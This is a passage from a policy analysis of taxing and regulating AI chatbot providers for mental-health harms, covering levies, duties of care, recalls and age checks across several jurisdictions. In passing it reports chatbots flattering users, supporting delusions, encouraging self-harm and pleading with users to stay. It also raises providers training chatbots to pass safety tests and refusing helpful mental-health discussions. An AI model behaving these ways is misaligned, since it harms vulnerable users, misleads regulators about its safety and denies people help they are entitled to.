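Illinois followed Chicago with a statewide fee on social media platforms, which Governor JB Pritzker signed into law on June 16. From January 1, 2027, platforms will pay 10 cents a month for each Illinois user above 100,000, 25 cents for each above 500,000 and 50 cents for each above 1 million. They may not recover the fee by charging users different prices based on location, and users can sue if they do, according to EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026). NetChoice sued over this fee too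 in September, according to Bilyk's *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says* (2026).

According to The Independent's *This state might start charging a social media fee* (2026), Pritzker's office justified the fee partly by citing social media's psychological effects on young people. It proposed spending the expected $200 million a year on education rather than mental health care.

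Neither charge is aimed at chatbots. The Illinois fee covers services that primarily let users interact with content from other users, which seems to exclude ChatGPT. Character.AI is less clearly excluded because its users create many of the characters. Chicago's definition is broader and mentions artificial intelligence as a type of content, but the city does not appear to have charged a chatbot provider.

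### Proposals to tax harm, jobs and wealth

In the Fortune opinion piece *Gen Alpha can’t write emails to grandma without ChatGPT*, Larz May (2026), who runs a digital wellness app, calls for a "Digital Harm Tax" that would include chatbots. It would tax compulsive features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and endless chat. Companies would get tax deductions for protective features, such as alerts to parents, or for making AI unavailable to children under 16. May does not specify a tax rate.

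The proposal would reward safer design with a deduction from federal corporate income tax. But according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and don't pay that tax, so the deduction would be worth nothing to them for now. A discount on the levy would work better. May takes Europe's green taxes as a model, but the European scheme that began in 2005 uses tradable emissions permits, not a tax. It also measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no comparable unit for compulsive design.

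Most of the year's AI tax bills have aims other than funding care. One House bill would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text that models process, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A legislature that passed such a tax could reserve part of the proceeds for mental health care without creating another charge.

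### How much a levy would raise

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. OpenAI would pay about $50 million a year at the lowest rate of Britain's gambling levy, 0.1%, and about $550 million at the highest, 1.1%. These figures use its worldwide revenue, and any one country could probably tax only the part earned there.

Congress gave the 988 line about $520 million for the 2024 financial year. The line received roughly 5 million calls, texts and chats a year in its first two years, so federal funding came to about $100 per contact. The higher levy could cover that funding for a year, and the lower one for about five weeks.

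Treatment costs much more per person. If a year of specialist care for early psychosis costs $15,000, the higher levy would pay for about 37,000 patients. If the users in OpenAI's 2025 statistics each showed signs of psychosis or mania for ten weeks, and ChatGPT caused 1% of their episodes, about 29,000 people a year would need care as a result. The levy could pay for all of them, but for only about one in eight if ChatGPT caused 10% of the episodes.

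On the Illinois scale, a provider with 3 million users in the state would owe $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above the first million, or $1.165 million a month. That is about $14 million a year, enough for 140,000 contacts with the crisis line or a year's care for about 930 patients.

Whether a levy is charged on revenue or on users matters a great deal to small companies. The table applies both methods to all of each provider's users, and assumes Character.AI's annual revenue is twelve times that of its best month.

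| | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $50 billion | $64 million |
| Users | 1.2 billion a week | 20 million a month |
| Levy at 1.1% of revenue | $550 million | $0.7 million |
| Levy on the Illinois scale | $7.2 billion | $116 million |

The per-user charge would equal 14% of OpenAI's revenue and nearly twice Character.AI's revenue. The charge on revenue would cost OpenAI 46 cents per user and Character.AI, a companion chatbot provider, less than 4 cents, even though companion chatbots handled emergencies worse than general assistants in the study that JCOTS describes.

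### What to charge for

Revenue and users are only two of the possible bases for a levy:

| Base | Cost of measuring it | How providers could avoid it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Low, because companies already keep accounts | Bundling the chatbot with other products | Earning less from chatbots, harmful or not |
| Users | Moderate, because someone must decide who counts | Splitting a service into smaller ones | Shutting out free users |
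| Hours of conversation | Moderate, because auditors must check private logs | Counting pauses as the end of a conversation | Shorter conversations, including useful ones |
| Minors' use | High, because providers must check everyone's age | Failing to recognize children | Excluding children, or not looking for them |
| Failures in safety tests | High, because regulators must keep writing new tests | Training the chatbot to pass the test | Safer replies, if the tests are realistic |

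Revenue is the easiest levy base to measure, but Google could sell Gemini in a package with email and storage, and tax officials would then have to decide how much of the price was for the chatbot. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A company that pays for a programming assistant may bring in far more revenue than a lonely teenager on a free account, even though the teenager may be at greater risk.

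Users are hard to count. In *Illinois’ New Social Media Tax Is a Shambles*, Walczak asks whether a person with three accounts is one user or three, and whether a traveler who opens an app during a layover in Chicago counts as an Illinois user. The law does not specify either. Chicago presumes that anyone with a local internet address is a resident unless the company proves otherwise, which gives companies a reason to collect home addresses.

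Thresholds could also let a company avoid the levy by splitting its users among several apps. A companion app with 400,000 Illinois users would owe $30,000 a month on the state's scale, but four apps with 100,000 users each would owe nothing unless the law counted apps with the same owner together.

A charge on hours could apply only above a daily threshold. At 10 cents for each hour beyond the first two in a day, the provider would pay $73 a year for a man who talks for four hours every night and nothing for someone who asks a few questions a week. The provider would have a strong reason to stop prolonging the man's conversations, but also a reason to cut him off abruptly, which could hurt someone already attached to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' trial also provided little evidence for charging by the hour.

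Tokens would be a worse basis for the levy than hours of use. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that officials could define a token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A program that writes software may also process millions of tokens without interacting with anyone who could become dependent on it.

A levy on minors' use would target the area of greatest public concern. But at $10 a child, a provider with 1 million young users would save $1 million by misclassifying a tenth of them as adults. The regulator would have to estimate the number of children independently, perhaps through surveys, and charge for those the provider missed.

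Only the safety-test levy directly lowers a provider's bill when its chatbot behaves better. Suppose a provider owes $10 million for each percentage point of test conversations in which its chatbot encourages self-harm, supports a delusion or refuses to help. If it fails 10% of them, it owes $100 million, and halving its failures would save it $50 million. The regulator would need a large test. With 1,000 conversations, chance alone could easily move the result between 8% and 12%, a difference of $40 million in the bill. With 10,000, the range would be about 9.4% to 10.6%, or $12 million. Running that many conversations is cheap, but clinicians would still have to check some of the grading.

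A levy based on revenue, safety test results and number of users would probably work best. If every provider paid at least 0.5% of its chatbot revenue, and those with the worst test results paid up to 1.5%, OpenAI's bill could range from $250 million to $750 million a year. The fund would have a fairly predictable minimum, and OpenAI could save as much as $500 million a year by making ChatGPT safer. A small charge per user, with an exemption for very small services, would keep risky apps with little revenue from paying almost nothing.

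Lawmakers would also have to decide which chatbots the levy covers. When California considered rules for companion chatbots, Robert Boykin of the industry group TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock interviews meets "a user's social needs", as PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues* reports. A levy on all chatbots would avoid that question.

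### Whether the wrong people would pay

Careful providers would still pay for some harm that careless ones cause. A discount for good test results would reduce this unfairness but not remove it, because the tests will be imperfect. The best defense of the remaining charge is that even a careful provider's chatbot may harm some users, and that the fund would pay to treat people whose illness nobody can trace to a particular provider. Careful households help pay for fire services in a similar way.

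Some users would also move beyond the levy's reach. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its numerical parameters, and run it without a provider. A free app based abroad might refuse to pay. But a charge of 46 cents a user per year would persuade few people to move, and a company that offers an open-weight model to the public as a chatbot would owe the levy like any other provider. High hourly charges would be riskier because the heaviest users would be the most likely to leave, and they might choose services with no safeguards.

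Providers would pass part of the cost on to users. If OpenAI recovered the whole $550 million from its 100 million subscribers, each would pay $5.50 more a year. The Illinois rule against passing on the fee would not prevent this. The wording Walczak quotes forbids only price differences based on location, so a platform could raise its price by the same small amount everywhere. *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* (Staats, 2026) describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on passing the cost to users.

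A levy that reflects harm ought to affect the price, so a moderate price rise is not a reason to reject it. The greater danger is that a provider ends its free service. Walczak warns that charges on accounts encourage paywalls, which would hurt poorer users most. Charges on revenue carry less of this risk because a free user who brings in no revenue doesn't increase what the provider owes.

### Keeping the money for care

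Governments can spend a levy's proceeds on something other than care, as most American states did with their tobacco money. Illinois included its social media fee in a package of new taxes expected to raise more than $800 million for its general budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media* (2026). A law can forbid transfers to other uses, as SB 3384 does for the 988 fund.

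That protection is incomplete. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on crisis services, adds $20 million from a levy, and then cuts its ordinary contribution by $20 million. Every dollar of the levy goes to crisis services, but callers are no better off. The law should therefore also require the state to maintain its existing spending, although a later legislature could repeal both rules.

A government that relies on levy revenue may become reluctant to reduce chatbot use, or to reward safety so generously that revenue falls. New Zealand's method for setting its gambling levy would help, because it starts from the cost of services and adjusts the rates every three years. A reserve equal to a year's spending would give clinics time to plan if income fell suddenly.

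Litigation makes a reserve more important. Maryland has collected over $327 million from its tax on digital advertising since 2022 while companies fought it in court, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh taxing social media*. NetChoice says its members made their first payments to Chicago under protest, a step companies often take to preserve a claim for a refund. If Chicago loses in court after spending $66.2 million, it may have to refund money it has already spent, and mental health services that depended on the tax would need other funding.

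## Duties of care for chatbot providers

A levy funds treatment for people chatbots have already harmed, whereas a duty of care makes the provider pay for prevention, and for fines or damages if it neglects the duty. The penalty has to be large enough to make prevention cheaper than neglect. The invented provider's safeguard costs $50 million a year. If a regulator has a one-in-four chance of finding out that the safeguard is missing, the provider saves money by ignoring the duty unless the fine is above $200 million. Even if the provider complies, users and their families bear the remaining $100 million of harm unless liability or a levy covers it.

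### Fixed lists and open-ended duties

Some duties require a fixed list of measures, such as showing the number of a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. Others require the provider to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a regulator or court decides afterwards whether it did.

A fixed list of duties is easy to follow and to check. An inspector can type a sentence about suicide and see whether the chatbot gives a helpline number. But a provider that has done everything on the list has no legal reason to do more, and lawmakers can list only the dangers they know about. Few would have thought to include sycophancy in 2022. An open-ended duty would have covered it once providers could foresee the harm, but they would have had to guess what a court might consider reasonable. British gambling rules combine the two approaches by requiring operators to look for a fixed list of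 warning signs while giving them some freedom in how to respond.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to assess the risks they pose to users and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows the measures in a code counts as having complied. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that Britain first planned a broad duty of care, but pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules that protect the companies that follow them.

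Parliament wrote the Act for social media, search engines and pornography sites, and it fits chatbots badly. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A companion app that meets these conditions could therefore encourage a girl to starve herself without breaching the Act.

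The gap became obvious in January 2026, when people used the Grok chatbot's account on X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X within a week of contacting the company. But it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because its users were not sharing the images with one another. Ofcom (2026) published a further update on the case in October.

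Ofcom has also investigated a companion chatbot provider, Novi, over whether it checks users' ages before showing them pornographic material. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* puts Novi's audience at nearly 6.5 million people a month, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain. The investigation does not cover whether Novi's characters make people dependent.

Ofcom does not appear to have fined a chatbot provider yet. Its clearest results come from pornography sites. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of one such site £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks. This suggests that fines can make a company adopt a measure that anyone can verify by visiting its website. It is much harder to verify whether a chatbot responds well to a suicidal user.

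The government is now extending the Act. In February the prime minister promised that no chatbot would get a "free pass" on safety (MLex, *No platform, AI chatbot will get 'free pass' on safety*, 2026). Parliament then used the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to give ministers the power to cover standalone chatbots. On December 8 the government opened a consultation on how to use that power (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations later that year.

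The new duties would concern illegal content, which in Britain includes encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm. It is not illegal for a chatbot to flatter a user, support a delusion or take the place of friends, so the extension would not cover many of the harms on JCOTS's list. Those harms may affect many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults also use AI chatbots, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

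### California, New York and the laws modeled on them

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the model for many other American chatbot laws. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol that prevents content encouraging suicide or self-harm and refers users at risk to a crisis service. Operators must also remind children every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them.

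Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum could help people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. But an adult who loses $50 worth of sleep would still have to show that the provider broke one of the law's rules, and none of them prohibits keeping adults awake.

Starting in July 2027, operators must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at recognizing distress, or that it was referring more users unnecessarily.

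New York's law took effect two months before California's. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces it. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks such as improving efficiency, whereas California exempts those "used only for" such tasks. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law, SB 243, appears to cover ChatGPT, but that New York's may not.

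By the end of July 2026, legislators had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and governors had signed 16 of them, according to JCOTS. Most of the proposals are fixed lists with much the same contents:

- regular notices that the chatbot is not human
- a protocol for users in crisis
- a ban on posing as a licensed medical professional
- reports on safety
- extra protection for minors
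- enforcement by the attorney general

A few laws also regulate design. Washington prohibits manipulative techniques that keep users engaged. Colorado bans rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a think tank paper that criticizes much of the new legislation.

JCOTS doubts that states can enforce these laws well. Attorneys general have small budgets and many other consumer problems, and no technical agency exists to settle what "reasonable efforts" means. The laws' long lists of exceptions may also exempt some mainstream providers. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions that the industry had requested.

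States can also act under older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a character named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". The board does not have to prove that the character made anyone ill.

No published study appears to have measured whether any chatbot law has reduced suicide, psychosis or dependence. There is some reason to doubt the most common measure, a notice that the chatbot is not human. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human. The notices cost little and may help the few who are confused, but users can learn to ignore them. A child who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night would also never see the three-hour reminder.

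### Australia, China and the European Union

Australia relies on a code that the industry drafted and the eSafety Commissioner can enforce. A chatbot provider must assess how likely its service is to produce restricted material, such as pornography or content about self-harm. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages. If the risk is medium, it can either check ages or make the material less likely to appear. The provider must also handle complaints, employ safety staff and report to the Commissioner every year.

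The code also requires websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, to make their customers follow it. This could influence the makers of small apps that a regulator would struggle to find one by one. Fraser and colleagues consider the Australian approach the most balanced of those they compared, although one of the researchers has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner. They note that the code contains few measures against unhealthy attachment.

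In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers from designing chatbots with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human contact. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

The cost of such a rule would depend mostly on staff. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users talked explicitly about suicidal plans, and each needed 20 minutes with a trained person, OpenAI would need about 17,000 full-time staff. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost nearly $700 million, or about 1.4% of its revenue. OpenAI could afford that, but it might struggle to hire enough qualified people, and users who confide in a chatbot because it is not a person might stop doing so.

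The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. It also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pleaded with lonely children not to leave might fall under the ban, but a regulator would have to show that it had caused such harm or was likely to. A separate EU law on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. Europeans harmed in this way may therefore find it easier to claim than Americans whose courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

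The table compares the maximum penalties, with an illustration for a provider the size of OpenAI, which has about $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | For a provider of OpenAI's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | $5 billion |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | $3.5 billion |
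| Australian code | eSafety Commissioner | Almost A$50 million | Roughly $33 million |
| New York's law | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | $5.5 million for a full year |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $1 million if 1,000 users each receive the minimum once |

Only the British and European maximum fines exceed the $200 million needed to make the hypothetical safeguard worth buying. OpenAI earns enough to cover New York's $15,000 fine in about ten seconds. The state's attorney general can also ask a court to order a provider to comply, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

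### Whether federal law will override the states

American providers may not have to follow the state laws for long. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of the exception. That may leave adults less protected, although they have also suffered documented harm.

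Congress could override the state laws. As introduced, the SAFE BOTS Act would require crisis policies for minors and a break reminder after three hours, and would block state laws on the same matters. It has since become part of a larger bill, the KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026, according to ITIF. By August no federal chatbot bill had become law.

A single national rule would be cheaper for small companies to follow and would protect children in states without their own laws. But if Congress overrode state laws on the same subjects, Californians could lose their right to sue under SB 243 and get little in return. The wording of the federal law would determine whether families could still bring ordinary negligence claims. Researchers would also lose the chance to compare states with different rules. A federal minimum that states could add to would avoid most of these losses.

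### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think none of the existing laws goes far enough. They want providers to owe users a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Besides the argument from externalities, they say a company that benefits from people's reliance on it owes them more than an ordinary seller does. The law already applies this idea to employers, among others.

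Under their proposal, a provider could not prove it had met its duty just by following a list of measures. OpenAI says it moves users in severe distress to a less emotive model and can alert parents. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most sophisticated attempt so far to deal with harmful attachment, but nobody outside the company can enforce it. Under a general duty, a court could ask why a rival had not done something similar, so one company's safeguards could raise the standard for the rest. The duty would be easier to apply to messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, which work against users' stated wishes, than to long hours of use, which experiments have not clearly linked to harm.

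ITIF objects that phrases like "duty of care" are vague and would lead to expensive, frivolous lawsuits. It also fears that providers would restrict helpful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. Legal uncertainty can indeed make providers too cautious. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year but prevents only $10 million of harm. If the provider sees a one-in-five chance that a court will require the safeguard and award $200 million for its absence, the expected penalty is $40 million, and the provider will adopt it. If the safeguard is a refusal to discuss eating disorders, users may lose much more than $30 million.

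A legislature could reduce this risk by combining a short, fixed list of duties with a general duty that only a regulator can enforce at first. The regulator would publish guidance and warn a provider before fining it for conduct the guidance did not mention. Victims could still sue over breaches of the listed duties. They would wait longer for compensation for new kinds of harm, but providers would have less reason to avoid difficult subjects.

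### Approval and recall

A general duty of care lets a provider release a chatbot first and defend it later. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, proposes treating companion chatbots more like drugs. Before release, a company would have to show that its chatbot had working safeguards, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. A regulator could recall chatbots already on the market. Bernstein argues that safer companies would lose users to their rivals unless the rule applied to every company.

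A trial before release could detect some of these harms. A company would need about 3,100 people, half of them given the chatbot, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.10 SD change in loneliness. That is fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited. But even a year-long trial of that size would probably miss a harm as rare as one breakdown in 10,000 users. The results of a trial lasting months would also be out of date if the provider changed the model every few weeks. Regulators could require full trials only for major changes, such as a new memory feature, and quick automated tests for the rest.

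Recall is the more practical half of the proposal. In most industries, companies recall products themselves because they know a regulator could force them to. Carmakers now fix some defects with remote software updates, and a chatbot provider could do the same. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days in 2025, when no regulator had the power to order it. Mandatory incident reports would help a regulator find less obvious faults. To reach foreign companies, Bernstein suggests making Apple and Google remove unsafe apps from their stores. Removing an app would not affect people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

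A sudden recall could itself hurt users. When OpenAI and Replika reduced the emotional features of their chatbots, some users reported a sense of loss. Bernstein treats such reactions as a reason to act before more people become attached. For users who are already attached, a regulator could order a gradual change with advance notice, unless the chatbot was encouraging suicide or posed a similar danger.

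Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because companies could redesign their products and bring them back. The comparison is weak for the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would bar minors from AI companions. A carmaker can sell a recalled car again once it has repaired the brakes, but the bill would require a provider to keep teenagers out even if it had strong evidence that its redesigned companion was safe for them.

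### A duty to protect or warn

These measures mainly protect the user, but a user may also endanger someone else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient in California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens.

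In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 American states that require therapists to protect or warn people whom a patient threatens, 17 that permit them to and four that have neither rule. Lior suggests a similar duty for AI companies. Breaching it would be negligence, so courts would not first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The duty might also extend to users who are a danger to themselves. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks, but that Google never restricted the account before his son's suicide.

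A provider knows its users far less well than a therapist knows a patient. In the earlier example, a monitoring system flagged 90 people who were planning attacks and about 12,000 who were not. Suppose trained staff read all these conversations, clear 99% of the harmless users and recognize 80% of the dangerous ones. They would report 72 dangerous people and about 120 harmless ones. The police could handle that many reports, but staff would have read the private conversations of about 12,000 innocent people and missed 18 of the 90 who were planning attacks.

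The provider often also has nobody in particular to warn. Poddar's intended victim was identifiable, but a user who writes about shooting strangers may not name a person or place. The provider could then only tell the police, who might not have enough information to act.

A duty to warn could discourage monitoring if providers are liable only for threats they know about, since they could reduce their liability by not looking for them. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness. A statute could remove the doubt by requiring a basic level of monitoring and limiting the duty to warn to serious threats that staff have reviewed.

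Lior raises the idea of asking adult users in advance to name an emergency contact, whom the provider could alert if the user seemed at risk of suicide. This would be less intrusive than calling the police. Some of the people most at risk would have nobody to name, and others would decline or stop confiding in the chatbot.

### Age checks and privacy

A rule that protects only children requires the provider to find out which users are children, which may mean checking everyone's age. ITIF warns that adults would have to give up their anonymity or show identity documents that some do not have. Software that estimates age from a user's face or behavior is less intrusive but makes mistakes. If it mistook 5% of 100 million adult users for teenagers, five million adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot.

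ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents can set once on a child's device and that every app must respect. This would avoid collecting documents from adults, but it would not protect children whose parents never set the flag, who may need protection most.

Rules that apply to users of every age avoid much of this problem. JCOTS recommends letting all users leave a conversation or delete an account without obstruction, and limiting chatbots' sycophancy by default. A provider does not need to know a user's age to stop a character from pleading with them to stay. Adults could choose a more flattering or romantic chatbot, and only those features would need an age check.

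ITIF opposes rules on sycophancy because the term is hard to define and because users prefer sycophantic chatbots. The first objection is fair, since users disagree about whether a reply is polite or flattering, and a regulator would have to define sycophancy through published tests. The second is weaker, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred a chatbot that made them less willing to make amends.

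Enforcement can also threaten privacy, since a regulator may need evidence from real conversations. It could appoint an outside auditor, as in Meta's settlement, and let the auditor read a small random sample with names removed. Test conversations would reveal nothing about real users, but providers could game them more easily. Parents' access is a harder problem, because some bills provide for collecting logs of children's conversations, and a gay teenager with hostile parents might be safer if nobody at home could read them. Alerting parents only to acute danger would expose much less than a full log, but even an alert could put a child at risk if the parents are the danger.
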